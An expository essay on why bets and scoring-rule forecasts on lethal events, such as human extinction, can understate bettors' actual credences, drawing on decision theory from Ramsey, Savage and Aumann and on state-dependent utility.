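# Whether the prospect of death makes rational experts bet too optimistically on existential risk

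## The argument and its premises

People often use bets to find out what others believe. If someone calls an event likely but turns down good odds on it, others may suspect they don't mean it, and newspapers quote the price in a busy betting market as if it were a probability. This practice is harder to apply to events that would kill the bettor. A person who expects to die in a catastrophe has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards, so a bet on the catastrophe is worth less to them than its odds suggest, and a bet against it is worth more. Some writers therefore suspect that bets, and perhaps expert opinion too, understate the risk of human extinction and other lethal events. The argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how a consistent person chooses under uncertainty, and to the study of forecasting.

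### A contract on one's own death

*When people ask for your P(doom)*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong from February 2023 or earlier, contains a compact version of the argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to a catastrophe, usually one caused by AI.) One participant imagines believing that they have a 20 per cent chance of dying in a car accident, and not caring what happens to their wealth if they do, even whether their heirs get it. They can buy a contract for $10 that pays $100 if they die this way. The contract is worth $20 on average, but they refuse it because they would lose $10 if they lived and would not care about the $100 paid to their estate if they died.

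Lowering the price would not help. The person also refuses the contract at $5 and at $1, so an observer who takes these refusals at face value infers a probability below 10 per cent, then below 5, then below 1, even though the person's actual estimate is 20 per cent throughout.

The reverse contract, which pays $100 if the person does not die in a car accident, would ordinarily be worth $80. This buyer should be willing to pay $95, because they gain $5 if they live and have no use for the $95 if they die. The same observer would now conclude that the buyer is almost sure they will survive. As the participant explains, the trade moves money from outcomes the buyer does not care about to outcomes they do, and the seller in effect becomes the buyer's heir. *Life contract*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, describes an instrument with the same structure. Bob pays Alice a sum now, and after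 a fixed period she returns it with a gain if he is still alive. If he has died, she keeps everything. The essay likens this to endowment insurance, so the preference behind the car-accident example need not be unusual.

### What a price normally reveals

The observer's mistake lies in a rule that works well elsewhere, and stating that rule requires a few terms. A person's credence in an event is the probability they actually assign to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this as the subjective notion of probability, a level of belief, in contrast to a notion based on how often such events have occurred. An extinction contract pays 1 unit of money if the lethal event happens and nothing otherwise, though "death contract" is a better name when only the bettor's own death is at issue. A survival contract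 pays 1 unit if the event does not happen. People already trade such opposite pairs on lesser disasters. *Catastrophe markets* (Pietruska) describes the "yes" and "no" shares that users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket trade on hurricanes and earthquakes.

A person's break-even price for a contract is the price at which they are indifferent between buying it and not buying it. At a price of 0.30, the buyer gains 0.70 if the event happens and loses 0.30 if it does not, so the expected gain and loss balance if the buyer's credence in the event is 30 per cent. In general, the break-even price equals the buyer's credence, provided the stakes are small and money is worth as much to the buyer whether or not the event happens.

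The inference depends entirely on that proviso. Marginal utility is what one more unit of money is worth to a person, and many things can make it differ between outcomes. The LessWrong participant gives a mild example, in which someone who buys most things in euros bets, in dollars, that the dollar will lose half its value against the euro. If they win, their $100 buys what $50 buys today. If they would pay at most $30 for this contract, and would otherwise spend the $30 at today's rate, they must think the fall about 60 per cent likely. An observer who infers 30 per cent from the price gets half the bettor's actual estimate. Death is the extreme case, because the winnings then buy the bettor nothing.

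Payment formulas for forecasters have the same weak spot. A forecaster with beliefs *p* over *n* possible outcomes reports probabilities *r*, and receives a score *s*ₖ(*r*) if outcome *k* occurs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives the standard expression for the expected payoff:

G(p, r) = Σₖ pₖ sₖ(r)

The scoring rule is proper if G(p, p) ≥ G(p, r) for every possible report, which means that nobody can expect to gain by reporting anything other than their belief. The sum weights each payoff only by the forecaster's belief, not by what the payoff is worth to the forecaster if outcome *k* occurs. The guarantee of honesty therefore covers only people who value money equally in all outcomes.

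The guarantee can also fail for other reasons. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), objects that the usual models assume experts care only about the reward, an assumption he calls patently false in many real uses. The experts in his model want to sway the decision that their forecast will inform. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that impatience alone is enough to break the guarantee. If an event may happen early and so settle the forecast early, a forecaster who prefers earlier payoffs does best to report a probability above their true expectation. The prospect of death has the opposite effect, lowering the reported probability.

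### Impossible, or merely worthless

Participants in the LessWrong thread disagreed about how to state the argument. The thread opened with the question of whether people who state a P(doom) are giving their "inside view" or their "betting odds". One participant answered that bettors should treat any scenario in which they die as impossible, because the expected utility of winning is zero. Another objected that treating an event as impossible is different from giving it zero utility. The participant who replied with the car-accident example accepted the distinction and added that bettors act as if the event were impossible because the winnings would be worthless to them.

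Both sides are partly right. The value of a prospect is its probability multiplied by its utility, so it is zero if either factor is zero, and a refused bet alone doesn't show which one is. Other choices can. The person with a 20 per cent credence in a fatal crash has good reason to drive less or buy a safer car, while someone who thought the crash impossible would not. "Treat it as impossible" is therefore sound advice for choosing among bets that pay out after the event, but bad advice for any choice that affects whether the event happens.

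The person who had asked the question objected that by "betting odds" they meant a person's actual belief after taking other people's opinions into account, not a wager. By "inside view" they meant what the person's own models predict before that adjustment. Using the term "betting odds" this way still assumes that the odds at which people would bet match their beliefs.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

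1. The contract pays only after the event has happened or its deadline has passed, so a winning extinction contract falls due when the bettor is dead.
2. Money that falls due then has no value to the bettor. Its marginal utility in that outcome is zero.
3. In every other respect the bettor is a consistent maximiser of expected utility: they weight the worth of each outcome by their credence in it, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.
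4. Other people read the bettor's prices as the bettor's credences.

Given the premises about timing, worth and consistency, the bettor's break-even price is zero for an extinction contract and a full unit for a survival contract, whether their credence in extinction is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Observers who read these prices as beliefs will see almost no risk. The bettor has made no mistake, and the bets are "too optimistic" only when someone uses them to estimate the probability of extinction.

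The premise that money is worthless after the event is the most open to doubt, since people leave money to their children and some disasters have survivors. If money keeps part of its value, the distortion shrinks but does not vanish.

The timing premise has exceptions as well. A bettor who receives the money in advance can spend it while alive, and a bettor who holds something tradable can sell it before the end. Buiter (2022) makes the second point against Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Berezin put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10 per cent but still advised investors to stay bullish on stocks, arguing that a portfolio's contents stop mattering once a missile is on its way. Buiter accepts this but replies that if investors are underrating the danger and later recognise it,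 share prices can fall while everyone is still alive, and those who bet on a fall will profit. The reply works for shares, because their value depends on profits in the years without a war, but it works less well for an extinction contract. No holder could enjoy the payout, so a buyer could profit only by reselling the contract.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the bettor will be around to enjoy winning if the catastrophe does not happen. Over long periods this assumption fails. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Linch quoted a half-joking suggestion from Metaculus, a site where forecasters earn points for accuracy. The suggestion was to give extinction by 2100 the lowest possible probability, because forecasters receive the points if humanity survives and nobody will care about them if it does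 not. Someone replied that the forecaster will almost certainly be dead by 2100 either way. One commenter multiplied a 6 per cent chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1 per cent chance that the user is alive and a 15 per cent chance that the user still cares, and got roughly one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such an unlikely reward. The same person who replied conceded that the joke may have some force for questions with nearer deadlines.

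### What follows for bets, statements and beliefs

The argument is used to support three conclusions of increasing strength. The weakest is that bets on lethal events imply lower probabilities than the bettors actually believe. This conclusion follows from the premises, and a story told by traders illustrates it. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), the Wall Street veteran Art Cashin recalls running into a saloon in October 1962 to report that he had tried to sell on a rumour of Soviet missiles in flight. An older trader called Jack told him he should have bought, because if the rumour was true the trade would never clear and they would all be dead. Robin Hanson, an economist who works on prediction markets, wrote in *Refuge Markets* that markets as a whole have an obvious problem with the end of the world, because nobody is left to collect. His post followed a talk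 at a conference on global catastrophic risks, recorded as the University of Oxford's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008).

The week of Cashin's story has become a test case for inferring beliefs from prices. In City AM's *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, Lars Christensen of Danske Bank takes the flat American stock market of those 13 days as a sign that the threat was less serious than people now think. Burdekin and Siklos (2020), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, put the fall at around 7 per cent and also infer that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. But prices would have stayed calm whatever traders believed if they had followed Jack's advice. Prices could also have stayed calm because, as a writer at Econlib (2017) explains, a share price measures the value of shares relative to other assets such as cash, and an apocalypse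 that destroys everything need not change that ratio. Burdekin and Siklos also cite Gallup polls, which put the perceived danger of war at 5 per cent by February 1963. Jack's reasoning cannot explain that low figure, because people answering a pollster have nothing at stake, but by then the crisis had been over for some months.

Low prices do not prove that anybody reasoned like Jack, either. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that the main trouble with such markets is that traders who overrate an existential risk lose money steadily, while those who underrate it lose nothing until the event happens, so the market never corrects the optimists. On that account, prices could be too low even if every trader bet exactly as they believed.

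A stronger conclusion concerns what experts say in surveys, tournaments and interviews, where the rewards are mostly points, prizes and standing. The fullest statement that names experts is in *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a contest in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) estimated the chance of various catastrophes. The post credits the worry to the blog's readers on Reddit. Nobody can be paid, congratulated or given a trophy if the world ends, so superforecasters, who are used to playing for such rewards, might lower their estimates, and specialists might do the same for the sake of prestige. The author doubts that this explains the results, partly because the organisers attached most of the money to other things. The argument about bets does not apply where no reward depends on the extinction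 forecast, and anyone who wants to extend it must show that reputation influences forecasts as money influences bets.

The strongest conclusion is that experts' credences are too low. The four premises don't support this, because they describe a person whose credence stays the same while their prices move away from it. The claim about beliefs needs a further, psychological premise, such as that people come to believe what they benefit from saying. The post on the tournament hints at such a premise by raising the question of whether specialists "might be subconsciously optimizing for prestige". Berezin's note shows how much the three conclusions can differ. He recommended the portfolio of someone who expected no war, but in the same note he published a probability of 10 per cent. This is only one strategist's note, but readers could learn his opinion from it directly.

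### Whose death

"Existential risk" is a loose term, which Beard and colleagues deliberately use to cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with them. The argument applies to these outcomes very unevenly because it depends on whether the bettor dies. An unqualified "P(doom)" could refer to any of three probabilities that one respondent in the LessWrong thread gave separately: 0.999 for their own death, 0.15 for most humans dying along with them, and 0.8 for humanity being wiped out within a few hundred years.

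When someone who has bet on a car accident dies in it, the seller can still pay, the heirs can spend the winnings, and friends can remember that the deceased predicted it. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Near that threshold, a bettor at average risk has about a nine in ten chance of surviving, so the prospect of death makes a winning contract only about a tenth less appealing. Extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, removes almost every possible bettor, along with the seller, the courts and the people who would remember the prediction.

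How much of a forecast the argument can apply to therefore depends on the hazard. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 for two kinds of disaster by 2100: a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and a near extinction that goes on to kill at least 95 per cent within 25 years. For nuclear war the figures were 2.86 per cent and 0.06 per cent, so nearly all of the risk was of outcomes with many survivors. For AI they were 6.16 per cent and 3.39 per cent, so more than half of the risk was of outcomes that would leave hardly anyone to collect on a bet. The comparison is rough, since these forecasts come from the same site whose users joked about forecasting extinction as low as the rules allow.

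## How the worth of money after death changes a betting price

If money keeps part of its value after the lethal event, the break-even price of an extinction contract lies between zero and the bettor's credence. Calculating the price requires the relative worth of money, k, which is the marginal utility of money if the lethal event happens divided by its marginal utility if it does not. For someone with k = 0.1, ten units of money in the lethal outcome are worth as much as one unit in the other. Economists call such preferences state-dependent utility, because the same sum is worth more in some outcomes than in others.

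### The price formula

Suppose a person with credence p in the lethal event buys one extinction contract at price q. If the event happens, they gain 1 − q units, each worth k. If it does not, they lose q units, each worth 1. They are indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

p · k · (1 − q) = (1 − p) · q

Solving for q gives the break-even price:

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If k = 1, the denominator is 1 and the price equals the credence. If k = 0, the price is zero. By the same reasoning, the break-even price of a survival contract is (1 − p) / (pk + 1 − p), which equals 1 − q. The two prices add up to one, as probabilities would, so an observer cannot detect the distortion by checking their sum.

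The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

q / (1 − q) = k · p / (1 − p)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into an addition:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln k

The log-odds of the price therefore equal the log-odds of the credence plus ln k, whatever the credence. A k of 0.1 lowers the price as much as evidence that is ten times as likely if the event will not happen as if it will, even though the bettor has learned nothing. The table gives the resulting prices for three credences.

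| Relative worth of money (k) | Shift in log-odds (ln k) | Price at p = 1% | Price at p = 20% | Price at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5% | 11.1% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | +0.69 | 2.0% | 33.3% | 94.7% |

For small risks, the price is roughly p times k, so a bettor with k = 0.1 appears to put the risk at about a tenth of their actual estimate. For larger risks, the price is a larger fraction of the bettor's credence, but the gap in percentage points can be much wider. At k = 0.1, the gap is widest for a credence of 76 per cent, which produces a price of 24 per cent.

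As long as k is positive, however small, the price rises and falls with the bettor's credence, and someone who knew k could calculate the credence from the price. If k is exactly zero, the price is zero for every credence short of certainty, so this calculation is impossible.

People may also trade simply because their values of k differ. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the risk at 20 per cent, but Ann has k = 1 and Ben has k = 0.1. A survival contract is worth 0.80 to Ann and 0.976 to Ben, so both gain if she sells him one for 0.90. An onlooker would probably infer from the sale that they disagree about the risk.

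The formula holds only for small bets, because large wins and losses change how much the next unit of money is worth. It also assumes that the buyer would otherwise have kept the stake until after the date, and that it too would have lost value if the event happened. In the currency bet from *When people ask for your P(doom)*, a price of $30 pointed to a credence of about 60 per cent because the buyer would otherwise have spent the $30 today. If they would otherwise have kept it in dollars, the formula with k = 0.5 gives only 46 per cent.

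The assumption matters even more for the survival contract. If someone would otherwise spend the stake before the lethal event, and values a unit spent now as much as a unit received after surviving, they will pay pk for an extinction contract but 1 − p for a survival contract. Their price for the survival contract is accurate even if k is zero. A buyer would pay nearly $100 for the reverse car-accident contract only if that money would otherwise have gone to their estate.

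### Scoring rules give the same answer

Scoring rules might seem to avoid the problem because the forecaster doesn't have to buy anything. Conitzer (2009) gives the two standard examples, both of them proper, in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*. For a reported probability r, the quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

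A forecaster with relative worth k discounts whatever they receive in the lethal outcome. Under the logarithmic rule they choose r to maximise

pk · ln r + (1 − p) · ln(1 − r)

Raising r slightly increases the left-hand term at the rate pk / r and reduces the right-hand term at the rate (1 − p) / (1 − r). The two rates balance at

r = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

which is the break-even price of an extinction contract. Under the quadratic rule, the rates balance when 2pk(1 − r) = 2(1 − p)r, and solving for r gives the same answer.

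The forecaster weights the two payments by pk and 1 − p, which add up to one only if k = 1. Dividing both weights by their sum turns them into q and 1 − q without changing which report is best. The forecaster therefore faces the same choice as someone who has a credence of q and values money equally in both outcomes. Under a proper rule, that person's best report is q by definition, so the forecaster's is too.

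Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster with p = 20 per cent and k = 0.1 who honestly reports 0.2 receives 0.36 if the event happens and 0.96 if it does not, an average of 0.84. A report of 0.024 pays 0.05 or 0.999, an average of 0.81, so the honest report earns more money. But if the forecaster values the payment in the lethal outcome at a tenth of its face value, the honest report is worth 0.775 and the lower one 0.800. The logarithmic rule sets an unlimited penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, but the best report still falls towards zero as k does.

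Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive a condition that covers every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event. The best odds to report equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the marginal utility of money if the event happens to its marginal utility if it does not. The forecasters in their model have the same utility function in both outcomes, so this ratio differs from one only when they end up richer in one outcome than in the other. A risk-averse forecaster who will receive a bonus if the event happens values further money less in that case, so the best response is to report too low a probability, which moves some of the reward to the outcome without the bonus.

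Armantier and Treich tested this in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, using rolls of two ten-sided dice so that they knew the true probabilities. The quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time. In two of the groups, participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. As the theory predicts, these bonuses led participants to report significantly lower probabilities, although the sizes of the effects across the whole experiment did not match the theory perfectly. The bonus makes extra money less valuable if the event happens, as death would. The result therefore supports the mechanism, but it does not show how large the distortion would be for a lethal event.

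Smaller payments do not solve the problem. Armantier and Treich point to a known result that a forecaster's report approaches their credence as the payments shrink towards zero. Marginal utility hardly changes over small sums, so risk aversion stops mattering. But the result assumes that, before any payment, money is equally useful to the forecaster in both outcomes. If k is 0.1, any payment, even one cent, is worth a tenth as much in the lethal outcome as in the other.

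### Paying in lottery tickets

Experimenters often deal with risk aversion by paying forecasters in lottery tickets. Under the quadratic rule, a score of 0.36 then earns a 36 per cent chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of 36 per cent of the prize money. The only possible outcomes are winning the prize or not, so the forecaster's expected utility rises in a straight line with their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, report that the method worked robustly in an earlier experiment in which participants knew the probabilities, and then evaluate it for personal beliefs.

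Lottery tickets do not remove the distortion caused by death. Let winning the prize be worth V₁ to the forecaster if the event happens and V₀ if it does not. If a report of r earns winning chances S₁(r) and S₀(r) in those outcomes, the forecaster maximises

p · V₁ · S₁(r) + (1 − p) · V₀ · S₀(r)

This is the earlier problem again, with V₁ / V₀ in place of k. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives the result for any proper rule paid in this way:

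r / (1 − r) = (V₁ / V₀) · p / (1 − p)

The prize can be large, because the ratio compares the worth of the whole prize in the two outcomes. If the forecaster has no heirs and will be dead when the organisers draw the winner, a ticket is worth as little to them as cash. Tsakas notes that researchers still argue over how well lottery tickets work against risk aversion, although he thinks the evidence favours them. The outcome would not affect the derivation, which assumes the tickets work perfectly.

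The same ratio appears when an interviewer never asks for a probability at all. In the method known as matching probabilities, a person compares a prize they will receive if the event happens with a lottery that awards the same prize with a known chance m, whatever happens. The interviewer adjusts m until the person is indifferent. The bet on the event is worth pV₁, and the lottery is worth m(pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀), because the person might win it in either outcome. Setting these equal and writing k for V₁ / V₀ gives

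m = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show more generally, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probabilities they give under lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. A promissory note here is a promise to pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so an extinction contract is one example.

Another remedy for risk aversion is to change the size of the payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how an organiser who knows the forecaster's utility function can apply its inverse to the score. For example, if utility is the square root of money, the organiser pays the square of the score, so the forecaster's utility equals the score. This works because the same function converts money into utility whatever the outcome. For a lethal event, the organiser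 would need a separate function for each outcome, and if k is zero, no payment after the event is large enough.

### Two meanings of "zero utility"

People sometimes justify the argument by saying that their utility is zero if they die. They may mean that being dead has a value of zero on the scale they use to compare outcomes, or that extra money adds no utility once they are dead. The argument depends only on the claim about extra money.

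The utility of dying with wealth w can be written as D + v(w), where D is how good or bad death is apart from money and v(w) is the worth of the money left behind. Buying a contract changes w but not D, so a person's expected utility contains the term pD whether or not they buy, and the term cancels when they compare the two options. The break-even price is therefore the same whether D is zero or minus a million. It depends on how quickly v rises with w, which determines k.

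Scoring rules have a similar property. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier adds an arbitrary constant to the logarithmic rule's payment for each outcome, and the rule stays proper whatever the constants are. A sponsor could therefore promise a large fixed sum if a catastrophe occurs without changing the best report of a forecaster who values every unit of money equally. The bonuses in Burkina Faso changed people's reports because they were paid in money, which changes how much a risk-averse person values further money, while a constant amount of utility has no such effect.

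How bad someone considers death does not determine how much they value money after it. A mother may put death at zero on her utility scale and still want to leave money to her children. Her k is positive, so she will buy a death contract if it is cheap enough. Someone else may dread death but value money equally whether they live or die. Their k is 1, so their betting price equals their credence despite the dread. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider this second case, in which survival adds the same amount of utility at every level of wealth, and call it probably unrealistic. It is still coherent, so fear of death does not by itself distort bets.

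One participant in the LessWrong thread refused the $10 contract, correctly explaining that dying brings no "$100 worth of utility function increase". This explanation is only about the difference the money makes.

The cancellation works only when the bettor cannot influence the event. If they can reduce the risk from p to p − r, one option contains the term pD and the other contains (p − r)D. The difference, rD, makes how bad death is central to the choice.

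### Paying for safety

Economists measure the value people place on a reduction in risk by their willingness to pay for it. Let U_L(w) be the utility of living with wealth w and U_D(w) the utility of dying with it. Pratt and Zeckhauser define the willingness to pay, m, for reducing the risk of death from p to p − r as the sum that leaves expected utility unchanged:

(p − r) · U_D(w − m) + (1 − p + r) · U_L(w − m) = p · U_D(w) + (1 − p) · U_L(w)

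For a small reduction, the benefit is r times the gap between the utilities of living and dying. The cost is m times the expected marginal utility of money. Setting benefit equal to cost and rearranging gives

m / r = (U_L − U_D) / (p · U_D′ + (1 − p) · U_L′)

where a prime marks a marginal utility. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, obtain this expression for someone who cares about their heirs but has no access to insurance. Dividing the top and bottom by U_L′ brings in k:

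m / r = G / (pk + 1 − p)

Here G is the gap in value between living and dying, measured in money at its worth to a survivor. The denominator is the same as in the betting formula. For a given G, a lower k reduces what a person will pay for an extinction contract and increases what they will pay for safety.

When k is below 1, the denominator also shrinks as p rises, so people at higher risk will pay more for the same reduction. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone at high risk will probably be dead whether or not they spend the money, so they expect to lose little by spending it. With k = 0, a person facing a 50 per cent risk will pay twice as much for each percentage point of reduction as someone facing almost no risk, and a person facing a 90 per cent risk will pay ten times as much. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend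 nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

They also apply the effect to a puzzle about Russian roulette from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People tend to value removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun more than reducing the number of bullets from four to three. Both changes lower the risk of death by one chance in six, but a rational player should pay more to go from four bullets to three, because a player facing three bullets still has an even chance of dying and having little use for the money.

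Pratt and Zeckhauser do not want governments to copy these payments. Money is worth little to a dying patient, but public money comes from everyone. They would therefore multiply the patient's willingness to pay by the patient's expected marginal utility of money, which cancels the denominator in the willingness-to-pay formula and removes the dead-anyway effect. Anyone inferring a belief from a betting price needs to make a correction for the same reason.

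The effect reverses if k is above 1. Breyer and Felder, who trace the idea to work from 1974 and 1980, describe how this can happen. A person whose resources are mostly future earnings, and who cannot buy life insurance, would leave their heirs short of money if they died. An extra unit of money is then worth more if the person dies than if the person lives. Such a person will pay less for safety as the risk rises, and will pay a price above their credence for a death contract.

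Evidence on which direction prevails is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which people usually offered to pay more to reduce their risk when their starting risk was smaller, the opposite of the dead-anyway effect. They also cite a panel study by Breyer and Grabka that found no significant link between the marginal utility of wealth and signs of risk such as age or a recent hospital stay. These findings cast doubt on the assumption that k is usually below 1 for ordinary deaths, but they are weak evidence about extinction, which leaves no heirs to provide for.

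Insurance can also change k. Breyer and Felder explain that in a perfect insurance market, a person who cares about their heirs moves money between the outcomes of living and dying until an extra unit is worth the same in both. Survival contracts can do this too. Someone with k below 1 who keeps buying them becomes richer if they live and poorer if they die, which raises k. If the odds are fair by their own credence, they stop when k reaches 1, and would then value one more small contract at that credence. The price formula therefore depends on what a bettor already holds. A person for whom money after death is always worthless never reaches a k of 1, however many survival contracts they buy.

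Pratt and Zeckhauser's worked example can be extended to show one person making both kinds of choice. This person has a wealth of 50, and their utility is ln(w) if they die and 10 + 5 ln(w) if they live. Extra money is five times as useful to them alive as dead, so k is 0.2. They face a 25 per cent risk of death and would pay up to 15.7, nearly a third of their wealth, to reduce it to 18.75 per cent. The formula for small reductions would suggest about 20, but such a large payment makes the person poorer and their remaining money more valuable to them, so they will pay less. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "high-payment" effect.

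The same utility functions imply the following prices for a death contract, shown with the amount the person would pay for safety. That amount is based on the rate for very small reductions in risk.

| Credence in death | Price of a death contract | Payment per percentage point of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 64.3% | 9.2 |

At a credence of 25 per cent, this person refuses any death contract priced above 6.25 per cent and buys survival contracts at 90 per cent. Someone who saw only these bets would conclude that this person was not very worried. But they would also give up nearly a third of their wealth to remove a quarter of the risk. Both choices maximise the same expected utility with the same credence, so making both is not a sign of confusion or bad faith. The safety payment alone would not reveal the 25 per cent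 credence either, because a greater dread of death would raise the payment just as a higher risk would.

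## Why bets alone cannot reveal a belief when stakes depend on the outcome

If money may be worth more in some outcomes than in others, many different beliefs fit the same bets, so the bets alone cannot show which belief a person holds. Decision theorists call this the identification problem, and it is much older than bets on extinction. A bet on one's own death is an extreme case. The founders of the theory of subjective probability knew about milder cases, and either designed their methods to avoid them or set them aside.

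### Ramsey's neutral propositions

The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a person's beliefs from their choices in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). His method begins with a proposition he called ethically neutral, meaning that the person does not care, for its own sake, whether it is true. For most people, how a coin lands is ethically neutral, unlike whether their children survive.

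The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows where the method needs neutrality. Suppose a person prefers prize A to prize B. They can have A if a proposition is true and B if it is false, or the other way round, and they are indifferent between these two options. If b is their degree of belief in the proposition and u is how much they value an outcome, then

b · u(A and true) + (1 − b) · u(B and false) = b · u(B and true) + (1 − b) · u(A and false)

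If the proposition is neutral, A has the same value whether the proposition is true or false, and so does B. The equation then simplifies to

(2b − 1) · (u(A) − u(B)) = 0

Since the person does not value A and B equally, b must be one half. Ramsey used propositions believed to this degree to build a scale of value, which he needed to measure other beliefs.

Indifference between two opposite bets shows a belief of 50 per cent only under neutrality, when the prize is worth the same whether or not the proposition is true. Suppose one bet pays $100 if a lethal event happens and the other pays $100 if it does not. Let b be a person's degree of belief that the event will happen, and let k be the worth of money to them if it happens, relative to its worth if it does not. They are indifferent between the bets when bk = 1 − b, which gives b = 1 / (1 + k). If k is 0.1, b is about 91 per cent, but an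 observer who overlooked the neutrality condition would report 50 per cent.

### Savage's assumption and Aumann's letter

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of subjective probability in 1954. In his theory, people choose between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's postulates, an observer can represent the person as maximising expected utility, with one probability function for the states and one utility function for the consequences. Utility depends only on the consequence, so $100 has the same utility in every state.

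The mathematician Robert Aumann objected to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to a chapter of his own. Aumann's example is a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it into the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either kill or cure her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances and asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets. But her death would change his life, including how much money is worth to him.

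Baccelli works through several ways in which the outcome of a bet might affect what the winnings are worth to the bettor. In one, Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. Winnings of x are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. A decision theorist offers him a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if she dies, and the other pays if an event occurs that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she lives. When the prize is 100, he bets on the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. When the prize is 9, he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is only 0.9.

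These choices violate Savage's fourth postulate, which says that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person would rather bet on, so the decision theorist has at least a warning that the method has failed. But Smith is not being irrational. As Baccelli argues, the postulate is a condition for the measuring technique to work, and a man can reason well and still have a different attitude to risk after his wife's death than before it.

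When the relative worth of money is constant, Smith's preferences show no sign that his break-even price for a bet differs from his credence. If an extra unit of money is worth a tenth as much to him if his wife dies as if she lives, whatever the size of the prize, then raising the prize makes every bet more attractive in the same proportion. His ranking of the bets therefore never changes, and his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Savage's theory then assigns him a single, well-defined probability, but this is his break-even price rather than his credence.

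If k is exactly zero, the theory assigns the event a probability of zero. Savage called an event null for a person who never cares which prize they would receive if it happened, and he gave null events a probability of zero. Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but considers this such an irreversible disaster that she would not care about any payoff she then received. The victory she expects is a null event by Savage's definition. The participant in the LessWrong thread who advised bettors to treat their own death as impossible was using the same definition, probably without knowing it.

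Savage conceded Aumann's point. In a reply quoted in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), he called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". This is a reasonable working policy, because a day's rain or a football result hardly changes what money is worth to most people. It does not help Mrs Smith, who is asking about an event for which the method fails.

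In Savage's theory, it is hard to defend inferring beliefs from bets by describing the prizes more fully. "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 as a widower" could count as different consequences, each with its own fixed utility. But the theory also relies on constant acts, which deliver the same consequence in every state. One of these would have to give Smith "$100 with my wife alive" in the state where she has died. For extinction, a constant act would have to let someone enjoy $100 after everybody is dead, and it is hard to see what it would mean to prefer or disprefer such an act. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, regard constant acts as a general problem for Savage's framework and propose to solve it with utilities that depend on the context.

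### Three beliefs behind one price

The price formula shows how little a bet can establish. Each row of this table describes a different person considering the same extinction contract.

| Credence (p) | Relative worth of money (k) | p × k | 1 − p | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 1 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 11.1% |

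In every row, 1 − p is eight times p × k, and only this ratio affects the price. If utility is linear in money, these three people will also agree about every other bet on the event, whatever the odds or stake, so offering them more bets would not help tell them apart.

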